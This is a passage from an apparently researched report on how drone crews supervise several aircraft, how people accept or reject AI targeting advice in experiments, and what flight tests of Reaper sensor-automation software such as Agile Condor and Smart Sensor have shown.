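More modes also give the operator more to remember. In another experiment, Calhoun and colleagues varied the level of automation in two linked jobs: assigning sensor tasks to drones and planning their routes. People performed better when both jobs had the same level of automation, because they were less likely to lose track of what the software was doing. Similar confusion could be dangerous in a strike if the sensor operator believed the automatic tracker was holding the laser on the target when it was not.

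Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, extended plays to teams that share several drones, and studied them together with camera-control tools. A different approach lets the software change its own level of automation, for example by taking over more work when the operator is busy. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, examine how such handoffs affect workload, awareness and trust. This approach is a problem for targeting because the software would take over the search just when the operator had the least time to check its results.

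Plays probably suit searching and surveillance better than attacks, because a single command such as "attack that truck" could combine identifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing the strike, while "watch this compound" leaves the important judgements for later.

### A hundred drones

The experiments with the most aircraft per operator come from drone delivery. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested pilots on a simulator from Wing, a delivery company that ran the study with Oregon State University. In one-hour sessions, a pilot supervised either 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 drones in flight. The simulated events included crewed aircraft coming near the drones and the weather turning bad. The researchers estimated workload from sensor recordings of heart rate, eye movements, speech and muscle activity.

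The pilots' workload did not differ significantly between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range. They also stayed well aware of the situation. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance.

That claim is too strong, because the data for the busier session came from six pilots, and a real difference can easily go undetected in a group that small. Everyone also did the busier session second, when practice may have helped, and the pilots knew roughly when the weather report would change. The result is still informative about delivery, where the drones handle most surprises themselves and the pilot responds to bad weather mainly by pausing the whole operation. Pausing a hundred drones takes about as much effort as pausing thirty, but a strike crew looking at five trucks has to identify each one separately.

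In a field study for DARPA that *GURU* cites, one operator supervised 100 robots of different kinds, and the operator's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. ZME Science reports that this often happened when the operator had to devise new tactics. Workload seems to depend heavily on how often the operator must solve new problems, which would explain why the delivery pilots found a similar number of vehicles easier.

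Work in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this shift away from counting vehicles. According to Unmanned Airspace, researchers at a 2025 meeting reported that communication demands had affected workload and performance more than the number of drones had. This is a problem for plans to give a Reaper crew more aircraft, since the crew already talks to a ground controller, an intelligence coordinator and distant analysts. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) examines the related burden of coordinating several aircraft among several operators.

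Aerospace America reports that operators in simulations at NASA's Langley Research Center consistently said they could not monitor several vehicles at once. They wanted more automation for routine work so that they could deal with emergencies.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) isolates the effect of the number of drones on workload. Participants watch seven-second clips of a flock of coloured drones, one of which disappears, and report its colour. The researchers also examine the size of the previous flock, because they expect people to judge their workload partly by comparing it with what came before. If they are right, an operator who suddenly goes from one aircraft to five could find the work harder than someone who has had five all evening. The experiment tests only the tracking of moving dots, so it cannot establish how many armed drones one person can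 safely supervise.

### Faulty automation

Unreliable software reduces an operator's capacity because the operator has to check it. Suppose one person supervises five drones, each of which raises six false alarms an hour. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the operator spends half of every hour checking false alarms. Ruff and colleagues found that less reliable software also lowered trust, especially as the number of vehicles grew. In experiments by Dixon and colleagues, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review, performance fell under a heavier workload even when the automation worked perfectly.

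The kind of error an automated system makes also affects what people do. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants monitor drones with a collision warning system that tended to miss dangers for some participants and give false alarms for others. They measured compliance (acting when the system gives a warning) and reliance (trusting that all is well when it gives none).

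People complied more with the system that missed dangers, probably because its warnings were usually real. When no warning came, they relied more on the system that gave false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with both systems when the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Crews could therefore report similar trust in two target detectors in a survey but use them very differently. Crews with an over-sensitive detector might ignore a correct flag on the pick-up, while crews with one that misses targets might keep searching the road themselves and neglect their other aircraft. Avoiding a collision is a much simpler judgement than identifying a target, so the size of the effect may be different in targeting.

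When one operator supervises several drones, a fault in one could also affect how the operator treats the rest, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. In *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, Dolan (2024) reports an experiment by Lyons and colleagues with 13 active and retired fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, a pilot monitored four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one of the drones was unreliable.

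The faulty drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other drones. Pilots who trusted a drone more reported less workload. Giving the drones different names and supposed abilities made no clear difference to trust.

Lyons warned that this was one study with a small sample. The pilots had also been told to look for errors, which people on a long, ordinary mission may do less carefully. Judging each drone separately is not always wise either. A broken camera affects one aircraft, but if a detector mistakes irrigation pipes for rockets, the operator should trust the whole fleet less, because every aircraft with the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

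### Hours with nothing to do

Most of a Reaper crew's time is far quieter than the busy sessions in these experiments. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a pilot of the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, who described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake".

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues tried to reproduce this. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The software prompted them for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and very few targets appeared. Participants could read, eat, talk or use the internet while cameras recorded them.

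Participants in the four-hour simulation spent almost half of the time distracted, and their ability to concentrate declined as it went on. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, the simulation required a person about 5% of the time, but participants kept themselves busy with it for 11%.

Distraction did not always hurt performance. The best performer concentrated for most of the session, but the runner-up, who was distracted for almost a third of it and returned to the screen at regular intervals, scored only 1% lower. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. Checking the screen every few minutes works if a target can wait to be found, but less well over a road where two men may load a truck and leave within a minute.

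Mkrtchyan and colleagues then tried to prompt this kind of switching with chimes. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. The chimes brought no overall benefit, and some students found them confusing because they were already watching the screen. On average the students were distracted for only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment, so there was little distraction for the chimes to reduce. Most also scored low on a test of how easily people get bored.

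Participants paid less attention in their second session than in their first. Several said they now knew the system and could watch it less while still feeling they were doing well. If two sessions can have this effect, crews with years of practice may be even more inclined to let their attention drop, though they also understand the stakes better.

Touch cues may be more useful to an operator than chimes. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 participants monitored autonomous ground vehicles and drones for hazards. They rated their awareness higher when the system used touch, with or without a visual display, than when it used a visual display alone. Their workload did not increase. But these ratings measure how aware participants felt, and a bored operator may feel well informed without being so. *Experimental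 Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness While Controlling* describes a more objective measure, the time a pilot takes to look at the right place when asked where a drone is.

An operator can move between boredom and overload within minutes. Someone supervising five quiet aircraft may have stopped paying attention when two of them detect possible targets, and must then work out what has already happened in both scenes at the same time. Experiments that test only busy sessions or only quiet ones do not measure this transition.

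### From the simulator to a Reaper crew

Students are less skilled than Reaper crews, so their results could underestimate what a trained operator can do. But the simulations made the work easier than it is for a real crew. In the boredom experiment, a colour code showed whether a target was hostile. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drones took off with targets already assigned. Participants did not have to tell rockets from irrigation pipes on an infrared picture, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

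The experiments' short duration is a larger problem. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster than real life to fit a strike of several hours into 30 minutes, which removed most of the waiting. Even the boredom experiment lasted only a third of a 12-hour shift, and its participants did not work consecutive nights. Fatigue in real units could make operators perform worse than these experiments suggest.

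The military operators Porat and colleagues tested are the closest match to Reaper operators, although each experiment had only five to ten of them. Seven of ten experienced operators could not manage three unrelated scenes for four minutes, so a plan for a Reaper operator to do so all night should need very strong evidence. The operators' success in following one vehicle with two cameras is weaker support for giving one person two armed aircraft, because following a known vehicle does not involve deciding whether to attack it.

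The experiments are most useful for finding out why people fail. Students let tasks queue up, lose time switching between aircraft and miss problems. Reaper crews would probably do the same, but the length of the delays and the number of aircraft one operator could handle would be different. To measure these, an air force would have to test its own crews on full shifts with several aircraft, in which nothing happens for most of the night and then two ambiguous trucks appear at once.

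## Experiments on accepting or rejecting a machine's target advice

Participants who supervised several drones rarely had to judge whether a target was hostile, but other experiments have studied that judgement by itself. Typically, a participant looks at a possible target, gets advice from a machine, and accepts or rejects it. Students and online volunteers often changed correct answers to match a machine's random advice. Officer cadets and soldiers were harder to sway, and in one experiment the machine's advice had no measurable effect on them.

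### Right and wrong ways to rely on advice

Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting that output more than its accuracy warrants. To measure both, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) sorts each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
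|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

If software marks the white pick-up as carrying weapons but the objects in the back are irrigation pipes, an operator who believes the software has accepted wrong advice (bottom left box). If the objects are rockets and the operator dismisses the mark, the operator has rejected correct advice (top right box).

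These labels work better for a large number of decisions than for a single one. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, a sensor operator working alone is right 80% of the time, and the operator cannot tell the detector's good calls from its bad ones. The operator does best by following every call. One call in twenty will be wrong, and each of those errors would count as automation bias in the table, even though the operator relied on the detector as much as its accuracy warranted. An experiment is therefore convincing evidence of bias only if the picture or the adviser's record gave participants reason to reject the advice.

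Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, a sensor operator might never look at a truck because the software did not mark it. Nearly all the evidence below concerns errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect errors of omission.

### Advice from a machine that was guessing

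The most alarming results come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They presented their task as a drone mission and showed participants pictures of children and of drone strike damage to make them take it seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

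A robot then agreed or disagreed. The participants did not know that it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of the truth. They answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them during the task whether they had been right.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the laboratory experiment changed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 American adults in an online version did so 67% of the time. They changed their decisions about firing about as often (62% and 67%). When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% among the students and from 65% to 41%, below chance, among the online participants.

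The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than its projected image, and in the online version a machine that gave its verdict in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid (65% against 68%). This matters for a Reaper crew, who would see only a label on a screen.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and online participants still rated it as better at the task than themselves. But they had little evidence that it was unreliable. Someone who is right 72% of the time, paired with an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time, should expect to disagree with the adviser in about 32% of rounds, or four out of twelve. The robot disagreed in six. Few people would notice that difference, and without feedback it was the participants' only clue that the robot was guessing.

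The task also tested memory more than recognition. The photograph that reappeared did not show whether enemies or civilians were there, so looking at it for longer did not help. Holbrook and colleagues accept that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that when people are unsure and cannot check, many will let a machine overrule them on a simulated decision to kill.

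### Knowledge, skill and training

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's by comparing features such as its wings and tail with a guide.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds under time pressure, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

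Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them and they had no reason to change. The figure for the people who worked with the robot was counted differently, so comparing the two makes the participants look too cautious. Counted the same way, the robot's partners changed their answers in about 30% of rounds in the laboratory and 35% online.

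The most persuasive adviser was a human analyst with extensive testing and training. Among advisers still in training, the algorithm was more persuasive than the human, possibly because people assume that even unfinished software is better than a novice.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people already knew about AI, which they measured with a single index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer on an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. On this reading, beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and those who know most come closest to relying on it the right amount.

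The curve alone does not establish this, because the advice was wrong half the time. A change could be an improvement or a mistake, and a low rate of change could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. The results of the changes are a better sign. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

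People who were less skilled at the task also relied more on an algorithm's advice. Those who had identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers on that advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the answer by looking.

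The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but these rounds include ones in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had reportedly been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often (11.7% and 11.4%). Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would make sense with real equipment, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy. The result therefore also shows how an exaggerated test record could mislead careful users.

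The figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. They say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, almost exactly match the number of easy rounds with an algorithm's advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. With five easy rounds per participant and an algorithm advising in about 45% of them, there would be about 520 such rounds for the cadets and 1,580 for the public.

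If the totals include rounds in which the algorithm agreed, a participant who gave a right answer and kept it after the algorithm agreed would count as averse, and the 45% would greatly overstate distrust. The result on automation bias still holds despite this problem. The cadets had done better in practice (77% correct against 52%), so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to be misled.

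The cadets' better results are harder to explain. West Point teaches them about AI and combat decisions, but it also selects its students. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become familiar. In the statistical model, being a cadet predicted fewer errors but knowledge of AI did not, which fits poorly with the idea that AI knowledge is the main protection against errors. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

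### Military participants who held back

Cadets identifying aircraft have a simpler job than a commander deciding on a strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, examines a situation closer to the commander's. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system that a military has used for targeting, and tested how it affected decisions about strikes.

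Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations, but also complains that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without testing for it.

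That complaint is fair, and no other experiment here has as many military participants or as realistic an aid. But comparing two sources cannot show whether people approve too many strikes overall. Suppose only five of every ten recommendations from each source are sound, and commanders approve nine of ten from intelligence officers and eight of ten from the machine. They are more cautious about the machine's recommendations but still approve at least three unsound strikes out of every ten it recommends.

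The preference for human sources might also be justified. A commander can ask an intelligence officer how a source knows about the rockets and whether anyone has seen them up close. Calling the preference "aversion" in the strict sense would require knowing that the machine was at least as accurate as the officers.

An Australian experiment tested labels on video, the form of advice a Reaper's sensor operator would be most likely to see. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report the experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each of 81 trainee officers watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, playing a gunner who operated a weapon remotely to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared, carrying a gun in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Participants could shoot only if they positively identified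 hostile intent.

Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by software that draws a box around an object and names it. The Australian Army Research Centre explains that such software can classify an object only if it is in the system's digital library. If the library contained rockets but no irrigation pipes, the software could fail to identify pipes correctly in the pick-up scenario.

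The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. The object the stranger carried mattered far more. The published estimates imply that in the sharper version of one scene, participants chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera.

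Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes, and that warning them the labels could be wrong may have led them to ignore the labels. The experiment was also small. Even in its most precise comparison, an effect that raised the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 60% would barely have reached statistical significance. The results are good evidence against a very large effect of labels, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

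### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Advice | What they could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students; 423 US adults online | Disagreed at random in half of rounds | Their own memory | Changed 58% and 67% of identifications when it disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Right or wrong at random | A partly hidden aircraft | Changed answers in 23% of rounds with advice |
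| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets; 702 members of the public | Right or wrong at random | Visible features, in the easier rounds | Followed wrong advice in 3.9% and 9.0% of rounds |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Strike information from an AI system or intelligence officers | The information supplied | Less willing to approve on the AI system's information |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Right, wrong or no labels | The video itself | No significant difference |

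How much people deferred to the machine probably depended largely on whether they could check its advice. They deferred most when they had only a fading memory to check it against, and much less when they could see the aircraft's wings or the stranger's hands. A Reaper crew could face either situation. In daylight at close range, a sensor operator may see plainly that a man is holding a shovel. On infrared at night, rockets and pipes may look the same, and a commander with only a labelled still image has even less information.

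The effect of expertise is hard to isolate, because only the West Point study gave military and civilian participants the same task. Sensor operators practise with infrared video constantly, so they should resist a wrong label on a familiar shape better than students would. Their practice helps less in judging whether men in a truck are fighters, which the video may not show.

Random advice makes an experiment easy to analyse, but it poorly represents a product that an air force would buy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong identification from a detector that was right about the last 49 trucks than from one that errs often enough to keep the operator alert. If so, experiments in which half the advice is wrong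 could understate automation bias, at least when participants can learn how often it is wrong.

Holbrook's participants could not find out whether the machine's advice was correct, which was realistic. A Reaper crew's first damage assessment covers only physical damage, so software that mistakes pipes for rockets could seem flawless to its users for months.

Expected harm to civilians made people more careful in two of the experiments. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to act on the machine's information when a strike would do heavy damage. Holbrook's participants were less likely to change their minds after identifying people as civilians than after identifying them as enemies. This caution would not protect a family that the software had wrongly labelled as a rocket team, because the estimate of civilian harm would not count them.

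Holbrook's participants changed their decisions about firing roughly as often as their identifications, which gives little sign that people are more careful about approving a strike than about judging an image. But in that task the decision to fire followed almost directly from the identification. A commander deciding on an actual strike also weighs the military advantage, the law and the option of waiting, and so has more reasons to refuse when in doubt.

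The order of events also differs. In the robot and aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they heard the advice. Detection software would often mark the truck before the operator had formed a view of it, so the operator would have no first answer to defend. The mark might also shape how the crew saw everything that followed, similar to the confirmation bias that investigators found in the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

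### What explanations can do

In the Israeli study, more detailed information raised approval of the AI system's strikes to the level for strikes based on human intelligence. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the machine's recommendations. These results are encouraging for designers who worry that crews will ignore good software.

A higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional strikes are sound. An explanation might list a phone signal, a visit to a known compound and the long objects in the truck. A commander could use the list to spot that the phone signal was a week old, but could also find the recommendation more convincing because it came with three reasons, even if each was weak.

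Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that most reduced automation bias pushed users to check the output independently. Holbrook and colleagues favour similar measures, such as making people think for a set time before they see the advice, or showing it only when they ask. Their cited evidence for these measures comes from a task about planning healthy meals, so the work needs repeating with a task closer to a strike decision.

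The sensor operator could, for example, be required to record what the objects look like before the software's label appears. This would preserve an independent judgement and take only a few seconds, which a crew that has watched the compound all evening can usually spare. It would not work for a search of a whole road, where the software's purpose is to tell the operator where to look.

To find out whether an explanation helps, an air force would have to attach it to wrong recommendations as well as right ones. A useful explanation would raise approval of the right ones and lower approval of the wrong ones. If approval of both rose, the explanation would only have made the software more persuasive.

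### What officers say about trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, asking them to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions of it, with features that varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths.

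*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) puts the sample at nearly 100 and notes that it does not represent the US military. In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities. The trainees trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate AI, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

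These preferences sound sensible but are hard to apply to a particular image. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. An operator at a console cannot see whether a detector is meeting that standard over a given road. As the earlier false-alarm calculation showed, software that detects 95% of targets can still be wrong about most of the objects it flags.

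Other results suggest that stated trust does not reliably predict behaviour. The West Point cadets scored almost the same as the public on general trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Across both groups, a person's trust score did not predict errors. The students who gave in to Holbrook's robot changed a decision about killing without being convinced that the robot was right, as they were no more confident in their new answers (about 48%) than in their old ones (about 49%).

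Experience with armed drones may not change stated preferences much either. An article in War on the Rocks describes a survey of ground controllers and observers who direct air strikes and artillery. Those who had controlled armed drones in combat did not differ significantly from the rest in their preference for crewed or uncrewed aircraft.

An air force that relies on such surveys could overestimate or underestimate the risk of officers accepting bad advice. Officers who say they distrust AI may still approve its recommendations at the end of a long shift, while others who praise it may check its output carefully. Lushenko's surveys are more useful for predicting which systems officers will want to adopt than how they will respond when a system is wrong.

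### Whether aversion makes the software safe

If soldiers tend to distrust machines, that distrust may help the person who approves a strike catch the software's mistakes, but only when the software wrongly recommends an attack. For example, a commander who hesitates over an AI recommendation to bomb a crowded street may prevent a disaster.

Civilians can die when operators distrust software that correctly identifies them as civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when the established practice of Patriot air defence missile units was to default to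 the automated settings. Errors in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

Distrusting all advice equally also leaves the proportion of mistakes unchanged. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, of which 90 are sound and 10 are wrong, and a sceptical commander rejects 40% of them without being able to tell which are which. On average, the commander approves 54 sound strikes and 6 wrong ones. That is fewer mistakes, but one in ten approved strikes is still wrong. To lower that proportion, the commander has to reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than sound ones, which requires evidence that helps tell them apart.

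Commanders who reject more of a machine's recommendations can still approve more wrong strikes if the machine produces many more targets. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in scale with a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Suppose 5% of the targets from each are wrong, and commanders approve 80% of the human process's targets but only 40% of the machine's. The human process would lead to 4 wrong strikes a year, and the machine to about 365, if the force had enough weapons to carry out every approved strike. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany also worry about more strikes on correctly identified targets. Armed forces have never attacked everything the law allows, partly because they could not find it all, and software could remove that limit.

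Aversion may also fade with familiarity. The software was new to participants in these experiments, and they used it only briefly. Operators in an earlier drone simulation got used to accepting plans that were usually correct, and a crew that works with the same detector every night could do the same.

Finally, people can distrust only the advice they see. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that AI can determine which options a commander gets to consider. If the software marks a pick-up but the rockets are in a truck it left unmarked, doubting the mark does not help the commander find them.

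## Flight tests of automated sensing, shared control and weapon release

A Reaper has flown with software that selects which pictures reach the crew. In other tests, one crew has flown three Reapers at once, and uncrewed jets built to accompany fighters have fired missiles. Unlike the simulator experiments, these flights involved real aircraft, radio links and weather. But most of the public accounts come from manufacturers and military press offices, and they describe successes but give no error rates.

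### From image to alert

Agile Condor is a computer in a pod that the defence contractor SRC developed for the Air Force Research Laboratory. A drone's sensors can collect more than the satellite link can carry or analysts can watch, so the computer examines the pictures on board and transmits only those that seem useful. TWZ's *Reaper Drone Flies With Podded AI* quotes a 2018 SRC paper that calls this approach "detect and notify".

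In the example of the white pick-up, a system of this kind would work roughly as follows.

1. *Image.* The camera or radar records the road.
2. *Detection.* The software finds a shape that resembles something it has learned to recognise and labels it "pick-up", usually with a confidence score.
3. *Track.* It links the detections in successive pictures, so that they count as one moving truck and not as hundreds of separate ones.
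4. *Cue.* If the truck matches what the crew asked for, the software sends an alert with a picture and a location.
5. *Human check.* The sensor operator looks at the picture, points the camera at the truck and judges whether it deserves attention.

The sensor operator sees the software's false alarms but gets no alert when it misses a truck. According to TWZ, Agile Condor would discard "empty" imagery without forwarding it. If a Reaper searched a road for six hours and the software sent ten 30-second clips, the crew would see five minutes of video, or about 1.4% of the total.

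That may be less bad than it sounds. SRC argued that analysts already could not review everything, so the fair comparison is with what they actually watch, which is less than the full six hours. That comparison would require a count of what the software and the analysts each missed.

General Atomics put the pod on an MQ-9. According to Unmanned Systems Technology (2019), the company planned to spend ten months on integration and use the flights to find out which machine-learning methods best found, identified and tracked targets of interest to the Air Force. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Successfully Demonstrates High-Powered Computing at the Edge* (2020) announced that the pod had flown from the company's training centre in North Dakota, and that the aircraft could identify objects by itself using its camera and radar.

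The company's president called the result "proof positive" that it could "accurately and effectively" speed up decisions. The announcement does not give an accuracy figure or state how many objects the software looked for, how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm. The stated purpose of the flights was to choose the best method, which would have required figures like these, so the engineers probably had some. TWZ reported that the general idea was still to have a person decide what to do with the information, including whether to strike.

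Janes' *JAIC Smart Sensor plays key role in USAF advanced ISR pod prototype* reports that the Agile Condor flight was part of a partnership in which the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center worked with the laboratory and General Atomics on detecting objects in video. By late November 2020 the centre had hired General Atomics for its own, larger project, Smart Sensor, which continued the object-detection work.

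### Software that points the camera

Smart Sensor does more than issue alerts. FlightGlobal reported that the first contract was worth $93.3 million and that its aim was to recognise objects, then use AI to control the aircraft's sensors and direct its flight. A detection can therefore change what the camera looks at next and where the drone goes.

*AI-Powered Sensing Technology to be Developed for MQ-9 UAS* (Ball, 2020) lists the planned equipment, including an electronic support system, the Reaper's radar and a tasking program called Metis. Operators would use Metis to state what they wanted from the mission, such as trucks on a certain road, and it would notify them when the aircraft found something relevant. The radar could detect a moving vehicle, the software could turn the camera towards it, and the operator would first learn of the truck from a close-up image.

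That close-up would be more useful than a distant speck, but it would result from a series of choices that nobody on the crew had made. While the camera was following the pick-up, it did not cover the compound behind the vehicle, and an operator who receives only the alert may not know that.

The Air Force tested the system over four weeks in April and May 2022. The press office of the Pentagon's AI organisation, which had absorbed the earlier centre, describes this as the first independent test of Smart Sensor on a government-owned aircraft (CDAO, 2022). Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed the software and named it the "Brain". It could control several sensors, draw inferences from their data and report observations without analysts on the ground. Air Force test pilots operated the aircraft.

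The team reportedly met "most" of its technical objectives. CDAO did not list them, so the unmet ones could be as minor as handling a data format or as important as recognising vehicles.

Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the centre's former director, distinguished between types of test. In a demonstration, developers show that a system can work, sometimes on a substitute aircraft. In a developmental test, professional testers examine a system that is still maturing. Smart Sensor had moved from demonstration to developmental testing, but Groen said it was "not yet an Operational Test environment". In an operational test, ordinary crews use the equipment under realistic conditions, and this type of test would reveal the most about human error.

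The head of the Air Force's MQ-9 office, Colonel Nicole Ruff-Lehman, said the aim was for operators to supervise aircraft and take manual control when a complex problem arose. Endsley warns about this kind of handover in her research. CDAO's account includes no measure of how quickly or well the operators took over.

General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024) mentions a later 90-day maritime deployment of Smart Sensor for the US Indo-Pacific Command in 2023, during which the system was "successfully demonstrated". A deployment that long could reveal much more than a four-week test, such as whether crews stopped checking the software once they were used to it. The company did not publish findings of this kind.

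Objects are also easier to find at sea than on a road because there is less clutter. Ships often broadcast their identity too, which gives the software a second source to compare with the picture. In General Atomics' *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, a vision of the future and not a test report, the software detects that a vessel broadcasting as a civilian trawler looks like a surveillance ship. Pick-up trucks don't broadcast their identity, so good results at sea may not carry over to the rockets and the irrigation pipes.

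The 2024 contract added $94.8 million, for about $188 million in total, and was due to end in March 2026.

### The Marine Corps version

The US Marine Corps, which flies a small fleet of MQ-9As, planned to put Smart Sensor into regular use. In the Corps's first description of the idea, reported in DefenseScoop's *Marines pursuing AI for sensor autonomy on multi-mission tactical drones*, the programme's director, Lieutenant Colonel Leigh Irwin, said the software would alert the sensor operator when something important appeared. It would inform the crew and "not make decisions". The Corps also wanted software that directed the aircraft itself, but that was too far off.

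By 2025 the plan covered more of the targeting cycle. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps to receive new smart sensor system for MQ-9 Reaper* (2025) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Eric Duchene on how an operator normally looks at a possible target repeatedly, first spotting it, then moving in closer, refining the picture and identifying it. Duchene said the software would automate this sequence and free the operator to develop a track and pass it on to other units.

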